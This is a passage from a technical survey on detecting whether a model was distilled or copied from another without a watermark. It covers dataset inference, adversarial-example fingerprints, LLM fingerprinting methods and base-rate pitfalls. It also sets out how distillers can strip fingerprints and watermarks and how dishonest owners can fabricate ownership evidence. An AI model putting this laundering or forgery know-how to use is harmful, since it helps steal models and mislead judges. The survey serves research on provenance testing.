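"Dataset Inference" measures the distance from a picture to the suspect model's decision boundary in two ways. Blind Walk repeatedly adds noise in one random direction until the suspect's answer changes, then records the distance. It does this ten times with each of three kinds of noise, giving 30 distances per picture, and requires only the suspect's top answers. MinGD uses the suspect's weights to search for the smallest change to the picture that leads to each other class. Blind Walk usually worked better, perhaps because the typical distance to the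 boundary reflects a model's confidence better than the shortest distance does.

The owner measures these distances in their own model for both private training pictures and public ones. They then train a small network to turn the distances into a score that separates the two groups, and repeat the measurements on the suspect model. A t-test checks whether the average scores of the two groups differ in the expected direction. If they do, the owner claims the model. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

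These are the results with ten private and ten public pictures, using Blind Walk:

| Suspect | CIFAR-10: difference in score | CIFAR-10: p-value | CIFAR-100: difference in score | CIFAR-100: p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the owner's own model | 1.82 | 10⁻⁴² | 1.97 | 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| student, owner's training pictures | 0.78 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.10 | 10⁻⁵ |
| student, other pictures, soft labels | 1.05 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.18 | 10⁻¹ |
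| student, other pictures, hard labels | 1.01 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.11 | 10⁻¹ |
| student, data-free distillation | 0.41 | 10⁻² | 0.41 | 10⁻² |
| independent model | −0.40 | 0.68 | −1.79 | 1 |

On CIFAR-10, hard labels passed on about as much of the trace as soft labels did. On CIFAR-100, ten pictures were too few to identify the students that had learned from other pictures. In most cases, fewer than 50 private pictures were enough for a p-value of 0.01. Testing 100 pictures took fewer than 30,000 queries, and these queries reveal the private pictures to whoever runs the suspect model.

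### Independent models with similar data

Dataset inference detects the influence of the owner's training data, which a model can show without being a copy. Maini and colleagues tested two public ImageNet classifiers, AlexNet and Inception V3, against a third model trained on the same pictures. The test flagged both with a p-value of about 10⁻³. The researchers intended this, because they count training on stolen data as theft. But an owner who trained on a public dataset could use the test to accuse everyone else who trained on it.

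Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, found false accusations even when two models shared no training pictures. They noticed that the independent model in the original experiment was unusually easy to clear of copying because it had trained on the same public pictures that the owner used to train the scoring network. They instead split CIFAR-10's training pictures in half and trained the owner's model on one half and an innocent model on the other.

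On CIFAR-10, the innocent model had a difference in score of 1.14 and a p-value of about 10⁻⁸, compared with 1.62 and 10⁻¹⁸ for the owner's model. On CIFAR-100, the innocent model's p-value was about 10⁻². Using more private pictures made the false accusation stronger. The difference of 1.14 is also higher than that of any distilled CIFAR-10 student in the table. This comparison is rough because the training sets differed, but a threshold strict enough to clear the innocent model might well clear the students too.

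Measurements by Liu and colleagues support this, though the four researchers who wrote the earlier critique also worked on that paper. On a normalised scale, a test run honestly gave one independent CIFAR-10 model a score of 90 and one copy a score of 73. On ImageNet and on CelebA, a face dataset, the highest-scoring independent model also scored above the lowest-scoring copy. Because the scores overlap, no threshold can separate the copies from the independent models on any of the three datasets.

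The cause of the false positives is unclear. The innocent model was trained on neither the owner's pictures nor the public ones, so its outputs should be similar on average for both groups. Perhaps CIFAR-10's training and test pictures differ slightly, or the scoring network had learned peculiarities of individual pictures. Szyller and colleagues tried a larger scoring network and, separately, more varied training data for it, but neither change eliminated the false positives.

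A copy can also escape the test. Szyller and colleagues trained a model on the owner's own data using adversarial training, which teaches a model to give the same answer when someone slightly alters a picture. This changes the distances that Blind Walk measures. The p-value rose to 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.43 on CIFAR-100, and accuracy fell by 6 and 13 percentage points. They didn't test a distilled student, but they expect the same result because a distiller can train the same way.

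### Conferrable adversarial examples

An adversarial example is a picture with a small alteration chosen to make a classifier answer wrongly. Many of these pictures also fool independently trained classifiers, so they are useless for identifying a copy. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, search for pictures that fool only a model and its students. They call these pictures conferrable and score each one as follows:

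Confer(x) = Transfer(S, x) · (1 − Transfer(R, x))

Transfer(S, x) is the share of the owner's students that give picture *x* a particular wrong label, and Transfer(R, x) is the same share among independent models. If 90% of the students and 20% of the independent models give that label, the score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. If every model gives that label, the score is zero.

To find such pictures, the owner trains 18 students on the original model's answers and 18 independent models on the correct labels. The owner then adjusts ordinary pictures to raise the score, changing no pixel by more than a set limit, and keeps those that score at least 0.95 on these 36 models.

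The scores were much lower on models not used in the search. With the smallest alterations, new students gave the target label to 85% of the pictures and new independent models to 42%, and the average score was 0.49. Larger alterations raised these rates to 98% and 75%.

Independent models match far more often than the 10% that guessing would give. Lukas and colleagues explain that the target label is often a similar class, such as "dog" for a cat, and that models trained on the same data share weaknesses. The binomial calculation would be badly wrong because it assumes random labels. The method still worked well in a small test with a threshold set by experiment, where every new student scored higher than every new independent model. IPGuard, an earlier method that uses pictures near the decision boundary, barely separated the groups, with students matching on 17.6% of its pictures and independent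 models on 16.3%.

Lukas and colleagues also tested different architectures on small versions of pictures from 100 ImageNet classes. The table shows how often each model gave the target label:

| Architecture | Student | Independent model |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, same as the owner's | 97% | 47% |
| ResNet56 | 99% | 50% |
| DenseNet | 90% | 47% |
| MobileNetV2 | 97% | 61% |
| VGG19 | 76% | 34% |

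Every student scores higher than every independent model, but the VGG19 student is only 15 points above the independent MobileNetV2. The owner used several architectures in the search for this test, which should help. On CIFAR-10, the owner used only ResNet20, and the fingerprint still identified DenseNet and VGG students.

Students trained on a different set of similar pictures matched the fingerprint even more often. But the method failed when a student started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and then learned from the owner's answers to CIFAR-10 pictures. Lukas and colleagues suggest that this student learned the task too quickly to pick up the fingerprint. Many distillers would start from a pretrained network, so they could lose the fingerprint without trying. Adversarial training also removed it, reducing the match rate to 15% while leaving the student as accurate as the owner's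 model.

### Shared mistakes

Conferrable examples require the owner to train dozens of extra models. Godinot and colleagues tried a much simpler method, which takes ordinary pictures that the owner's model misclassifies and checks whether the suspect model gives the same wrong answers. On two existing benchmarks, this did about as well as the best published fingerprints.

They also proved a lower bound on how often one such query clears a model that isn't an exact copy. If the owner's model has accuracy α, the suspect has accuracy α′, and they disagree on a share δ of all pictures, the probability is at least

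(δ − (1 − α′)) / (1 − α)

Suppose the owner's model and the suspect model are each 90% accurate and disagree on 15% of pictures. When the owner's model is right, the two disagree only if the suspect is wrong, which happens on at most 10% of pictures. The remaining disagreements, at least 5% of pictures, must be among the 10% that the owner's model gets wrong. A randomly chosen mistake by the owner's model therefore clears the suspect at least half the time.

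The theorem guarantees detection only for exact copies, and a distilled student will make some mistakes of its own. Godinot and colleagues take the success of such a simple method mainly as a sign that the benchmarks are too easy. For instance, the models in a benchmark that aren't copies may have been trained on an entirely different dataset. A test that correctly rules those out could still mistake a competitor's model for a copy if it was trained on similar pictures.

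### Dishonest accusers

Natural fingerprints also give a dishonest owner considerable freedom to choose the evidence. Liu and colleagues showed that a false claim requires little cheating. For conferrable examples, the accuser skips the part of the search that avoids fooling independent models, and so finds pictures that fool nearly every model. For dataset inference, the accuser slightly alters their own training pictures to move them further from the boundary, then trains the scoring network on the altered pictures. As with trigger sets, committing to the evidence in advance doesn't expose the fraud.

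The table compares false claims with the highest threshold that Liu and colleagues considered for each method. The victims had different training data from the accuser's model and, where known, a different architecture. For dataset inference, the figures are scores on the normalised scale.

| Innocent model | Conferrable examples: threshold | False claim | Dataset inference: threshold | False claim |
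|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87% | 94.3% | 90 | 100 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 46% | 72.6% | 76.5 | 100 |
| Amazon's image-recognition service | 36% | 68.4% | 20 | 99.9 |

An honest dataset-inference test of the Amazon service gave a score of 0. With a less strict threshold, even an accuser whose CIFAR-10 model had 75% accuracy could claim one with 86%. Preparing the pictures took about 14 minutes, not counting training the ten helper models. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes the same weakness in methods that measure how far apart two models' outputs are. In the attacks it reports, independent models ended up about as close to the accuser's model as genuine copies, or closer.

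For conferrable examples, a judge could prevent this by generating the pictures. The owner would commit only to the model in advance, and the judge would run the search if a dispute arose. This doesn't work for dataset inference, because the accuser can tamper with the training pictures beforehand. A judge could also train several independent models and reject any evidence that would also identify them as copies. Liu and colleagues warn that an accuser who can query those models may tailor the evidence to pass this check, so the judge would have to limit the number of claims or make them expensive.

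### Finding the teacher of an open-weight model

*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for cases where anyone can download the student but the possible teachers are available only through APIs. The method needs neither the teachers' weights nor any training data, but it does need a list of candidates that includes the actual teacher.

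For classifiers, they train a generator to produce pictures that the student classifies confidently and that cause activity in its layers similar to what it recorded during training. They send these pictures to the student and to every candidate, and score candidate *k* by how closely its probabilities match the student's:

S_k = (1/N) Σₙ 1 / (KL(student(xₙ) ‖ teacher_k(xₙ)) + ε)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *N* is the number of pictures, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The test picks the candidate with the highest score. For text-to-image models, the test compares the pictures that each model generates from an empty prompt and the same random noise.

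| Task | Candidate teachers | Correct with one query | Correct with 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifiers | 4 | 62% | 87% |
| ImageNet classifiers | 3 | 47% | 75% |
| text-to-image models | 3 | 89% | 100% |

The perfect result for text-to-image models covers only ten students. Five of them had the same teacher, Stable Diffusion XL, so a test that always named that teacher would be right half the time. Three others came from a method that prunes the teacher before distilling it, so they started as pruned copies of their teachers rather than as new models. The classifier results are better evidence about distillation between architectures, because each teacher had students of every architecture in the test.

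Every student in these experiments had a teacher on the list. The method always returns the best match, so it would return a "teacher" even for a model that wasn't distilled from another. Shi and colleagues therefore tested whether pairs of text-to-image models were related, using ten true pairs and 20 false ones. The accuracy was 86% with 50 pictures and 80% with 100. Answering "unrelated" every time would be right 67% of the time, so the test is much weaker without the assumption that the teacher is on the list.

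The method also depends on the student imitating its teacher closely. When the teacher's answers had less than half the weight in training and correct labels had the rest, the student could be as far from its teacher as from an independent model with the student's architecture. Detection then fails, even though the student learned from the teacher.

### A fair control group

The evidence from a natural fingerprint is only as good as the independent models used for comparison. They should include models trained on separate data from the same distribution, and none of their training data should have been used to build the test. If the owner's training data is public, the comparison also needs models trained on that same data. Otherwise the owner can show only that the suspect model was trained on the data, not that it learned from the owner's model.

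The independent models should also resemble the suspect in architecture and accuracy. The independent VGG19 matched 34% of the conferrable examples and the independent MobileNetV2 matched 61%, so an owner who tested only the VGG19 and set a threshold of 50% would wrongly identify the MobileNetV2 as a copy. In the original version of dataset inference that Szyller and colleagues reproduced, the control model was only 64% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 92% for the owner's, which made it easier to recognise as independent than a more accurate model would be. If the suspect started from a pretrained network, some controls should too. Some controls should also be distilled from other teachers, since distillation itself may change how a model behaves near its decision boundary.

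Finding no false positives among ten independent models is weak evidence that a test's false-positive rate is low. If the true rate were 25%, this would still happen about 6% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, an owner needs to test 299 independent models and find no false positives. Liu and colleagues report a training time of 18 minutes per CIFAR-10 model, so training 299 would take about 90 hours on one graphics processor. For a model that takes weeks to train, the owner would have to use other companies' existing models as controls, without knowing for certain that they are independent.

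## Tests that identify a distilled language model without a watermark

Language models have natural fingerprints, such as the phrases they favour and the pattern of their weights. Researchers designed most tests for these fingerprints to catch developers who fine-tune a model with public weights and release the result as original work. Unlike a fine-tuned copy, a student model trained from scratch doesn't inherit the original model's weights.

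### Weights and internal representations

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of a network's hidden units to test whether two models are related. This order is arbitrary and comes from the random starting weights, so unit 17 in one model has no reason to resemble unit 17 in a model that started separately. The test pairs up the most similar units in two models. In a fine-tuned copy, most units pair with the one in the same position, but in independent models the positions agree only by chance. Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture and identified all 69 related pairs. One descendant had trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2.

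"Independence Tests for Language Models" defines a student with its own random starting weights as independent, even if it learned from the other model's outputs. The test can't detect such a student because the order of the teacher's hidden units doesn't affect the outputs the student learns from. Another version of the test aligns the units first and can compare models with different architectures. It was used to identify which layers of Llama 3.1-8B had become layers of the smaller Llama 3.2-3B, but those layers had also inherited weights from the larger model.

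Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, compare representations, the lists of numbers that a layer computes for each text. They give two models the same 200 questions and calculate

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Each row of *X* is the first model's representation of one question, minus the average row, and *Y* is the same for the second model. ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if both models arrange the questions in the same way, even when their layers differ in size, and near 0 if the arrangements have nothing in common. At one layer of Llama 2, descendants scored 0.997 and unrelated models scored 0.22.

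This measure doesn't require shared weights, so it might detect a fresh student. The results for FuseLLM seem to support that. FuseLLM has almost the same weights as Llama 2, but it combines the predictions of two other models, OpenLLaMA and MPT. It scored 0.67 against OpenLLaMA and 0.62 against MPT, whereas a direct comparison of the weights gave 0.02 and 0. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method identifies all three sources.

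However, FuseLLM also scored 0.9996 against Llama 2. CKA is the cosine of an angle, so 0.9996 corresponds to less than 2 degrees, and FuseLLM's 0.67 against OpenLLaMA corresponds to about 48 degrees. If both comparisons used the same layer and questions, ordinary Llama 2 must score between 0.65 and 0.69 against OpenLLaMA. So the similarity probably existed before FuseLLM learned anything from OpenLLaMA.

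These fingerprints work very well for copies that inherit weights. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026), REEF and a weight-based method called HuRef identified the right base model for all 48 modified offspring, while two methods that use secret trigger keys did so for 52% and 58%. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that its weight fingerprint also withstands "distillation-related modifications". However, the tests used variants of existing models, so the result isn't evidence about students with fresh weights.

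When a distiller starts from a public model, a fingerprint may identify that model instead of the teacher. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) compared the tokens to which different models assigned the highest probability after 250 short prompts. They tested five students that DeepSeek had made by distilling its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, into Qwen and Llama models. Each student's base model ranked first or second among 33 candidates.

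### Naming the wrong developer

An owner without access to the weights has to rely on outputs, which vary from one answer to the next. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes output-only fingerprints as less reliable for this reason. The best-known sign of distillation is a chatbot that gives another company's name when asked who made it. A student model could learn to do this from answers in which the teacher identifies itself.

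Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, measured how often this happens under pressure. An automated tool kept varying its questions to get past the models' trained self-descriptions, and another language model judged the replies. The table shows how often models claimed to be another known model, for base models and for the chat versions that developers made from them:

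| Model | Base | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 21.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 28.8% | 8.2% |

The base models and their chat versions probably differ because chat training taught the chat versions the right name. A developer can therefore hide this sign of distillation with little effort. Lee and colleagues instead interpret the difference as more distillation in the base models, but each chat version starts from its base model, so it has learned from at least as much text by other models.

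Phi-4 should be an easy case because Microsoft relied heavily on GPT-written text to train it, but it did not have the highest rate of false claims. It mostly named Microsoft, or Microsoft together with OpenAI. Lee and colleagues suspect that its developers had curated the data about its identity.

A false claim about a model's identity is also weak evidence of deliberate copying. The web contains many chatbot conversations, and a base model can learn "I am ChatGPT" from them. Models also make things up. When Lee and colleagues asked who had developed "PersonGPT", a name that models had invented in earlier replies, Llama, Gemini and GPT models all made up answers.

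### Similar answers

Lee and colleagues also had a language model rate how closely other models' answers resembled those of GPT-4o, on a scale from 1 (very different) to 5 (very similar). The ratings covered style, logic and content on three sets of prompts. Llama 3.1-70B had the lowest average, 3.63, and an earlier version of GPT-4o had the highest, 4.24. The other models fell within this narrow range, including Phi-4 at 4.05.

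A small Qwen model was trained on GPT-4o's answers to check that the score responds to distillation. On one set of prompts, all of which the model had trained on, its score rose from 3.55 after one pass over the data to 4.22 after three. This result shows only that the score can detect memorised answers.

The known students of DeepSeek-R1 are a better check. On mathematics problems, six of them scored between 3.24 and 3.78 against R1. Llama 3.1-70B, which Lee and colleagues consider one of the less distilled models, scored 3.73 against GPT-4o on problems from the same collection. They also compared two of the R1 students with o1-preview, an OpenAI model that wasn't their teacher:

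| Student of DeepSeek-R1 | Similarity to R1 | Similarity to o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| built on Llama, 70B | 3.78 | 3.76 |
| built on Qwen, 32B | 3.77 | 3.65 |

The true teacher comes out ahead, but by so little that nobody could have named it with confidence from these scores.

### Habits of phrasing

*Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a student's teacher could be identified from five candidates: two Llama 3 models, Mistral, Mixtral and Gemma 2. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The students were copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, trained to summarise texts, answer questions or follow instructions.

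Simple comparisons failed to identify the teacher. A classifier that used only the similarity between student and teacher texts had an average AUC of 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Choosing the candidate that best predicted the student's text didn't work either, because a teacher can be worse at predicting its own student's writing than another model's.

Sentence structure worked better. Wadhwa and colleagues replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "a gripping tale of" becomes determiner, adjective, noun, preposition. They took the 50 most common four-word patterns in the candidates' writing, trained a classifier to tell the candidates apart by these patterns, and applied it to the students' texts. For comparison, they trained another classifier on sequences of one to four actual words:

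| Task | Parts of speech | Word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| news summaries | 60% | 58% |
| medical summaries | 71% | 68% |
| film review summaries | 54% | 44% |
| CommonsenseQA | 69% | 56% |
| OpenbookQA | 51% | 48% |
| QuaRel (reasoning questions) | 59% | 50% |
| general instructions | 55% | 56% |

All of these accuracies are far above the 20% expected by chance, but even the best classifier is wrong more than a quarter of the time. The classifier also has to name one of the five candidates, so it would assign a teacher even to a model that had none of them. Using GPT-2 made the experiment unusually clean because it is older than all the candidates. It can't have been trained on their writing from the web, so any trace must come from the distillation. An owner testing a recent model can't rule out web text as the source.

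### Comparing a suspect with its earlier version

The most accurate test so far needs an earlier version of the suspect model. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, collect answers from each candidate teacher and measure how well both versions predict them. For a text *y*, the score is

score(y) = ℓ_R(y) − ℓ_S(y)

where ℓ is the average negative log-probability per token, *R* is the earlier version (the reference) and *S* is the suspect. A positive score means that the suspect predicts the text better than its earlier version did.

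Suppose that ℓ falls from 1.20 to 0.80 on candidate A's answers and from 0.90 to 0.75 on candidate B's. The drop is 0.40 for A and 0.15 for B, which points to A. Comparing only the suspect's values, 0.80 and 0.75, would favor B, because B's text was easier from the start.

Rawat and colleagues trained 24 student models on about 1,000 answers each and kept the 19 that had improved at mathematics. With four candidate teachers, the test identified the right one for all 19, even when the test prompts came from a different collection. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher. They then tested seven published models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and correctly identified R1 from ten candidates every time.

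These results depended on the teacher's reasoning traces. When the test used only R1's final answers, it identified the right teacher for none of the seven. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, offer a possible reason. They had distilled models solve new problems, then compared the probability of each sentence under the teacher, the original student and the distilled student. Sentences that were much more probable under the teacher than under the original student appeared most often near the beginning, where the model analyses the question and plans its approach. A final answer omits most of this analysis and planning. Some companies also show customers only a summary of their models' reasoning.

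Deciding whether a model had any of the candidates as its teacher is harder than choosing between them. Rawat and colleagues required the best candidate to beat the runner-up by a minimum margin on two sets of prompts. To count false alarms, they removed the true teacher from the list, so that any name the test gave would be wrong. They set the margin using other students, either including or excluding students of the same teacher:

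| True teacher | Students detected | False alarms, teacher included | False alarms, teacher excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

Llama 3.3 doesn't write long reasoning traces, and its students' margins were mostly too small to count. The false-alarm rate was 5 in 19, or 26%, for a teacher that wasn't used to set the margin.

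The reference model must also suit the suspected student model. In one test, using a base model instead of a chat model as the reference reduced the method's accuracy from 100% to 0%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models had no close predecessor, so Rawat and colleagues used GPT-2 XL as the reference and called the outcome highly uncertain. An unusual prompt can also make the teacher harder to identify. When the researchers used a specialised format to generate the training answers, the test identified the teachers of only two of the four students. It identified the teachers of three after the researchers showed the candidate teachers examples of the student's writing.

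An owner who still has their model's training data doesn't need an earlier version. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses that data to test whether a model, or just a text, is independent of the owner's model. The p-values are exact, but the tests need either a lot of text from the suspected model or a collection of retrained models. A judge would also need access to the training data, which many companies are reluctant to disclose.

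### Resemblance without distillation

Two models can resemble each other because they learned from the same text. Wu and colleagues measured this by comparing the 20 tokens each model considered most likely after a prompt. If two lists have 8 tokens in common, they contain 32 different tokens in total, and the similarity is 8/32 = 0.25. They averaged this over all the prompts and subtracted the overlap between lists for different prompts, which mostly reflects common words:

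| Relationship | Pairs | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| same training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.35 |
| student of DeepSeek-R1 and its own base model | 3 | 0.33 |
| same developer, next generation | 30 | 0.25 |
| no documented relationship | 418 | 0.17 |

Models that shared only their data were as similar as models where one had started from the other's weights. The top row covers only three pairs from one family, Pythia, but shared data also made models from different organisations and with different architectures more similar. RWKV, a recurrent network trained on the same public text collection as Pythia, scored 0.43 against Pythia when Wu and colleagues compared the final outputs. Models with no documented relationship scored 0.15.

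Public web text now includes a great deal of writing by popular chatbots. Two developers who collect it separately will both train on some of the same chatbot's answers, and their models may pick up its phrases, answer layout and even its name without either developer querying it. Comparing a suspect model with its earlier version removes what both versions had already learned, but the newer version may have trained on a more recent copy of the web that contains more of the chatbot's writing.

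Some of this text comes from datasets that other people made. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) used public documentation to trace four language-model releases and found 1,060 dependencies on other models and datasets, in chains of up to eight steps. The models in these chains had written training examples, filtered data and judged answers. In several cases the developers hadn't known about a dependency, so a company could train on a rival's answers without realising it.

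A very small p-value shows that a model's preference is real, but it doesn't rule out these explanations for it. Rawat and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's o1 and o3 models use unusual typographic characters, and tested whether other models had learned to expect them. Four students of o1 clearly had, with scores from 0.057 to 0.073. But three of nine control models, which the researchers did not expect to be students of o1, also scored significantly above zero. One, a Gemma model, scored 0.037, with a p-value of 5 × 10⁻¹¹.

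### Descent, exposure and similarity

How much a positive result proves depends on which of these explanations the test can exclude. *Stemma* (2026), a test that uses only a suspect's written answers, counts two models as related if they are identical or linked by derivation, and as unrelated if they merely have similar training or performance. For distillation, it helps to distinguish descent from a model's weights, exposure to its text, and mere similarity:

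| Positive result | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| matching weights or hidden units | descent from the model | who taught it afterwards |
| very similar representations | probable descent, if models with similar training data score much lower | whether a fresh student would also match |
| claiming to be another model | at most, exposure to text that names that model | whether the text came from the web, or the model made the claim up |
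| similar answers or phrasing | similarity, and the closest candidate on a list | whether the true source is on the list |
| better prediction of a teacher's text than in an earlier version | probable exposure since that version | whether the developer queried the teacher, bought a dataset or collected web pages |
| exact test with the owner's training data | some dependence on the owner's model | the route by which it arose |

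Even radioactivity, the trace that watermarked text leaves in a model trained on it, shows only that the model was exposed to marked answers, which can also circulate on the web. To show that a company deliberately collected those answers, the owner of the watermarked model needs evidence from outside the suspected model, such as records of API queries.

### When few suspects are copies

Suppose an owner screens 1,000 models, 20 of which are distilled copies of the owner's model. The test flags 90% of copies and 5% of other models. These rates are only for illustration. It will flag 18 copies, but also 49 of the 980 innocent models. By Bayes' theorem,

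P(copy | flagged) = (0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.067 ≈ 27%

If few of the suspected models are copies, nearly three quarters of the accusations can be wrong, even with a test that flags only 5% of innocent models. If half the suspects were copies, about 95% of the models flagged by the same test would be copies. An owner with good reason to suspect one company is closer to the second case than an owner who screens every new release.

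The same calculation applies to published accuracy figures. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) reports over 90% precision and 80% recall in identifying models derived from others, meaning that over 90% of the pairs its test flagged were related and that the test found 80% of the related pairs. Precision depends on how many of the tested pairs are related. If half were, a precision of 90% would imply a false-positive rate of about 9%. With the same error rates and only 2% of pairs related, precision would fall to about 16%.

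Shared web text makes this worse because it raises the false-positive rate for the models an owner is likely to suspect. If the rate in the first example were 20% instead of 5%, the test would wrongly flag 196 models, and only 8% of all flagged models would be copies.

A second test helps if its errors are unrelated to the first test's. At the original rates, about 16 copies and 2 innocent models would fail both tests, so 87% of the models failing both would be copies. But the same chatbot text may cause false positives in both a test of phrasing and a test of similar answers. If half of the 49 innocent models also failed the second test, only 40% of the models failing both would be copies.

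In this example, a single test would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1% for 95% of its flags to be correct. To show that rate with 95% confidence, an owner would have to run the test on roughly 3,000 independent models without a false alarm. Few organisations train large language models from scratch, and the models they produce share much of their training data, so the owner would struggle to find even a small fraction of that number.

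## Comparing a distiller who holds the weights with one who uses an API

An owner who concludes that a suspect model is a distilled copy may still not know whether its maker stole the weights or sent queries to an API. The route determines what the student could learn from and which marks could have reached it:

| | With the weights | Through an API |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's answers | probabilities for every class or token | text, one class or a few scores |
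| Hidden features | the output of every layer | none, unless the service sells embeddings |
| Gradients through the teacher | exact | only approximations |
| Number of queries | limited by the distiller's own hardware | limited by price and by the provider |
| Who can watch the queries | nobody else | the provider |
| The student's starting weights | the teacher's own layers, another model, or random numbers | another model or random numbers |

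Someone with the weights may not need to distil. Lukas and colleagues also tried to remove marks by altering the stolen model directly, such as by pruning or fine-tuning it. They tested ten schemes that put the mark in the model itself. Such changes removed the marks of all ten on CIFAR-10 and nine on ImageNet, in much less time than it takes to train a student. But the attacker in these tests knew which scheme the owner had used, and no single change worked against every scheme. A thief who doesn't know the scheme may prefer distillation, which removes many kinds of mark without anyone having to find them.

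### Marks that exist only on the server

Some marks are in the software that sends out a model's answers rather than in the model itself. The *DAWN* component sits between a classifier and its API and falsifies under 0.5% of the answers. A customer who trains a student on the answers also trains it on the false ones, which then serve as the student's trigger set.

For each input, the component computes a keyed hash, a number that looks random to anyone without the secret key but is always the same for the same input. It splits the 256 bits of the hash into two halves. The first half, *h*, decides whether to falsify the answer:

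falsify if h < r · 2¹²⁸

where *r* is the share of answers that the owner wants to falsify. The second half determines how to shuffle the highest probabilities among their classes. If the classifier's real answer is 90% "cat" and 8% "dog", the customer might receive 90% "dog" and 8% "cat". Sending the same picture again produces the same false answer, so repetition doesn't expose it. A slightly altered picture would have a different hash, so *DAWN* proposes hashing a coarse summary of the classifier's internal response to the picture instead.

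With *r* at 0.5%, a customer who sends 50,000 pictures receives about 250 false answers. In tests with 250 false answers in the training data, students trained in the ordinary way usually learned nearly all of them. Every customer sends different pictures, so the set of false answers also identifies the customer. But honest customers also get one wrong answer in 200. On CIFAR-10, Lukas and colleagues found only one attack that removed this mark. It averaged the API's answers to several cropped or flipped versions of each picture.

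*DAWN* offers no protection once someone has the weights. The classifier never learned DAWN's false answers, so the stolen model gives the real ones. A student trained on them inherits no mark, and the owner can't trace it to a customer. The same applies to TwinMark's pattern in the class scores and to text watermarks added during sampling, such as green lists and SynthID. Query limits and monitoring don't help, because no query reaches the provider.

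Owners can try to put such a mark into the weights instead. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) distinguishes schemes that train the model to produce the watermark from schemes that edit its weights directly. One of the editing schemes needs an extra bias layer at the end of the model. No prominent open model has one, so a thief can simply disable the added layer.

Training the watermark into the model seems more promising. *MarkTune* (2025) does this with a text watermark and a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, then distils that model's probabilities into a student of the same size and architecture. The detection rate fell only from 98.2% to 91.6%, and the student's text was of similar quality. This tests laundering directly, but *MarkTune* doesn't test smaller students, and a student with a different architecture would be an even harder case for the owner.

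### Converting a model instead of training a new one

Having the weights also makes it much cheaper to produce a student with a different architecture. Several research groups have converted transformers into models that need less memory for long texts. They did this for efficiency rather than to remove watermarks, but their results show how much a launderer could save.

A transformer alternates between two main kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) process each token separately. An attention layer multiplies each token's representation by learned matrices to produce a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. Leaving out a scaling factor, its output at position *t* is

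o_t = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, with aᵢ = exp(q_t · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q_t · kⱼ)

The sums run over the tokens up to *t*, so the layer has to store all their keys and values. Without the exponential and the division, the terms can be regrouped:

o_t = Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢ · q_t) = (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q_t = S_t q_t

The matrix S_t has a fixed size, and each new token adds one term to it. Suppose the keys and values are single numbers, with keys 2 and 1, values 3 and 5, and a query of 4. The sum over tokens is 3 × 8 + 5 × 4 = 44. The stored state is 3 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 11, and multiplying it by the query also gives 44.

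A layer of this kind can therefore start with the old matrices for queries, keys and values. It doesn't compute quite what the original layer did, so it needs more training. The Mamba and RWKV model families use more elaborate layers of this type, which also learn what information to discard.

Bick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers to SSMs*, converted Phi-1.5, a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, into a Mamba model in three stages:

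- For 80 million tokens, they trained each new layer to match the teacher's table of how much every earlier token contributes to every later one.
- For 160 million tokens, they trained each new layer's output to match the output of the attention layer it replaces.
- They then copied the teacher's remaining weights, including the MLP layers and the token embeddings, and trained the whole model to match the teacher's final probabilities for 2.76 billion tokens.

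An API user can't carry out the first two stages, which need the teacher's internal values. To see how much those stages matter, Bick and colleagues trained several versions of the student on 5 billion tokens each. With all three stages, the student averaged 62.7% on six benchmarks. With only the last stage, which still included the copied weights, it averaged 54.5%.

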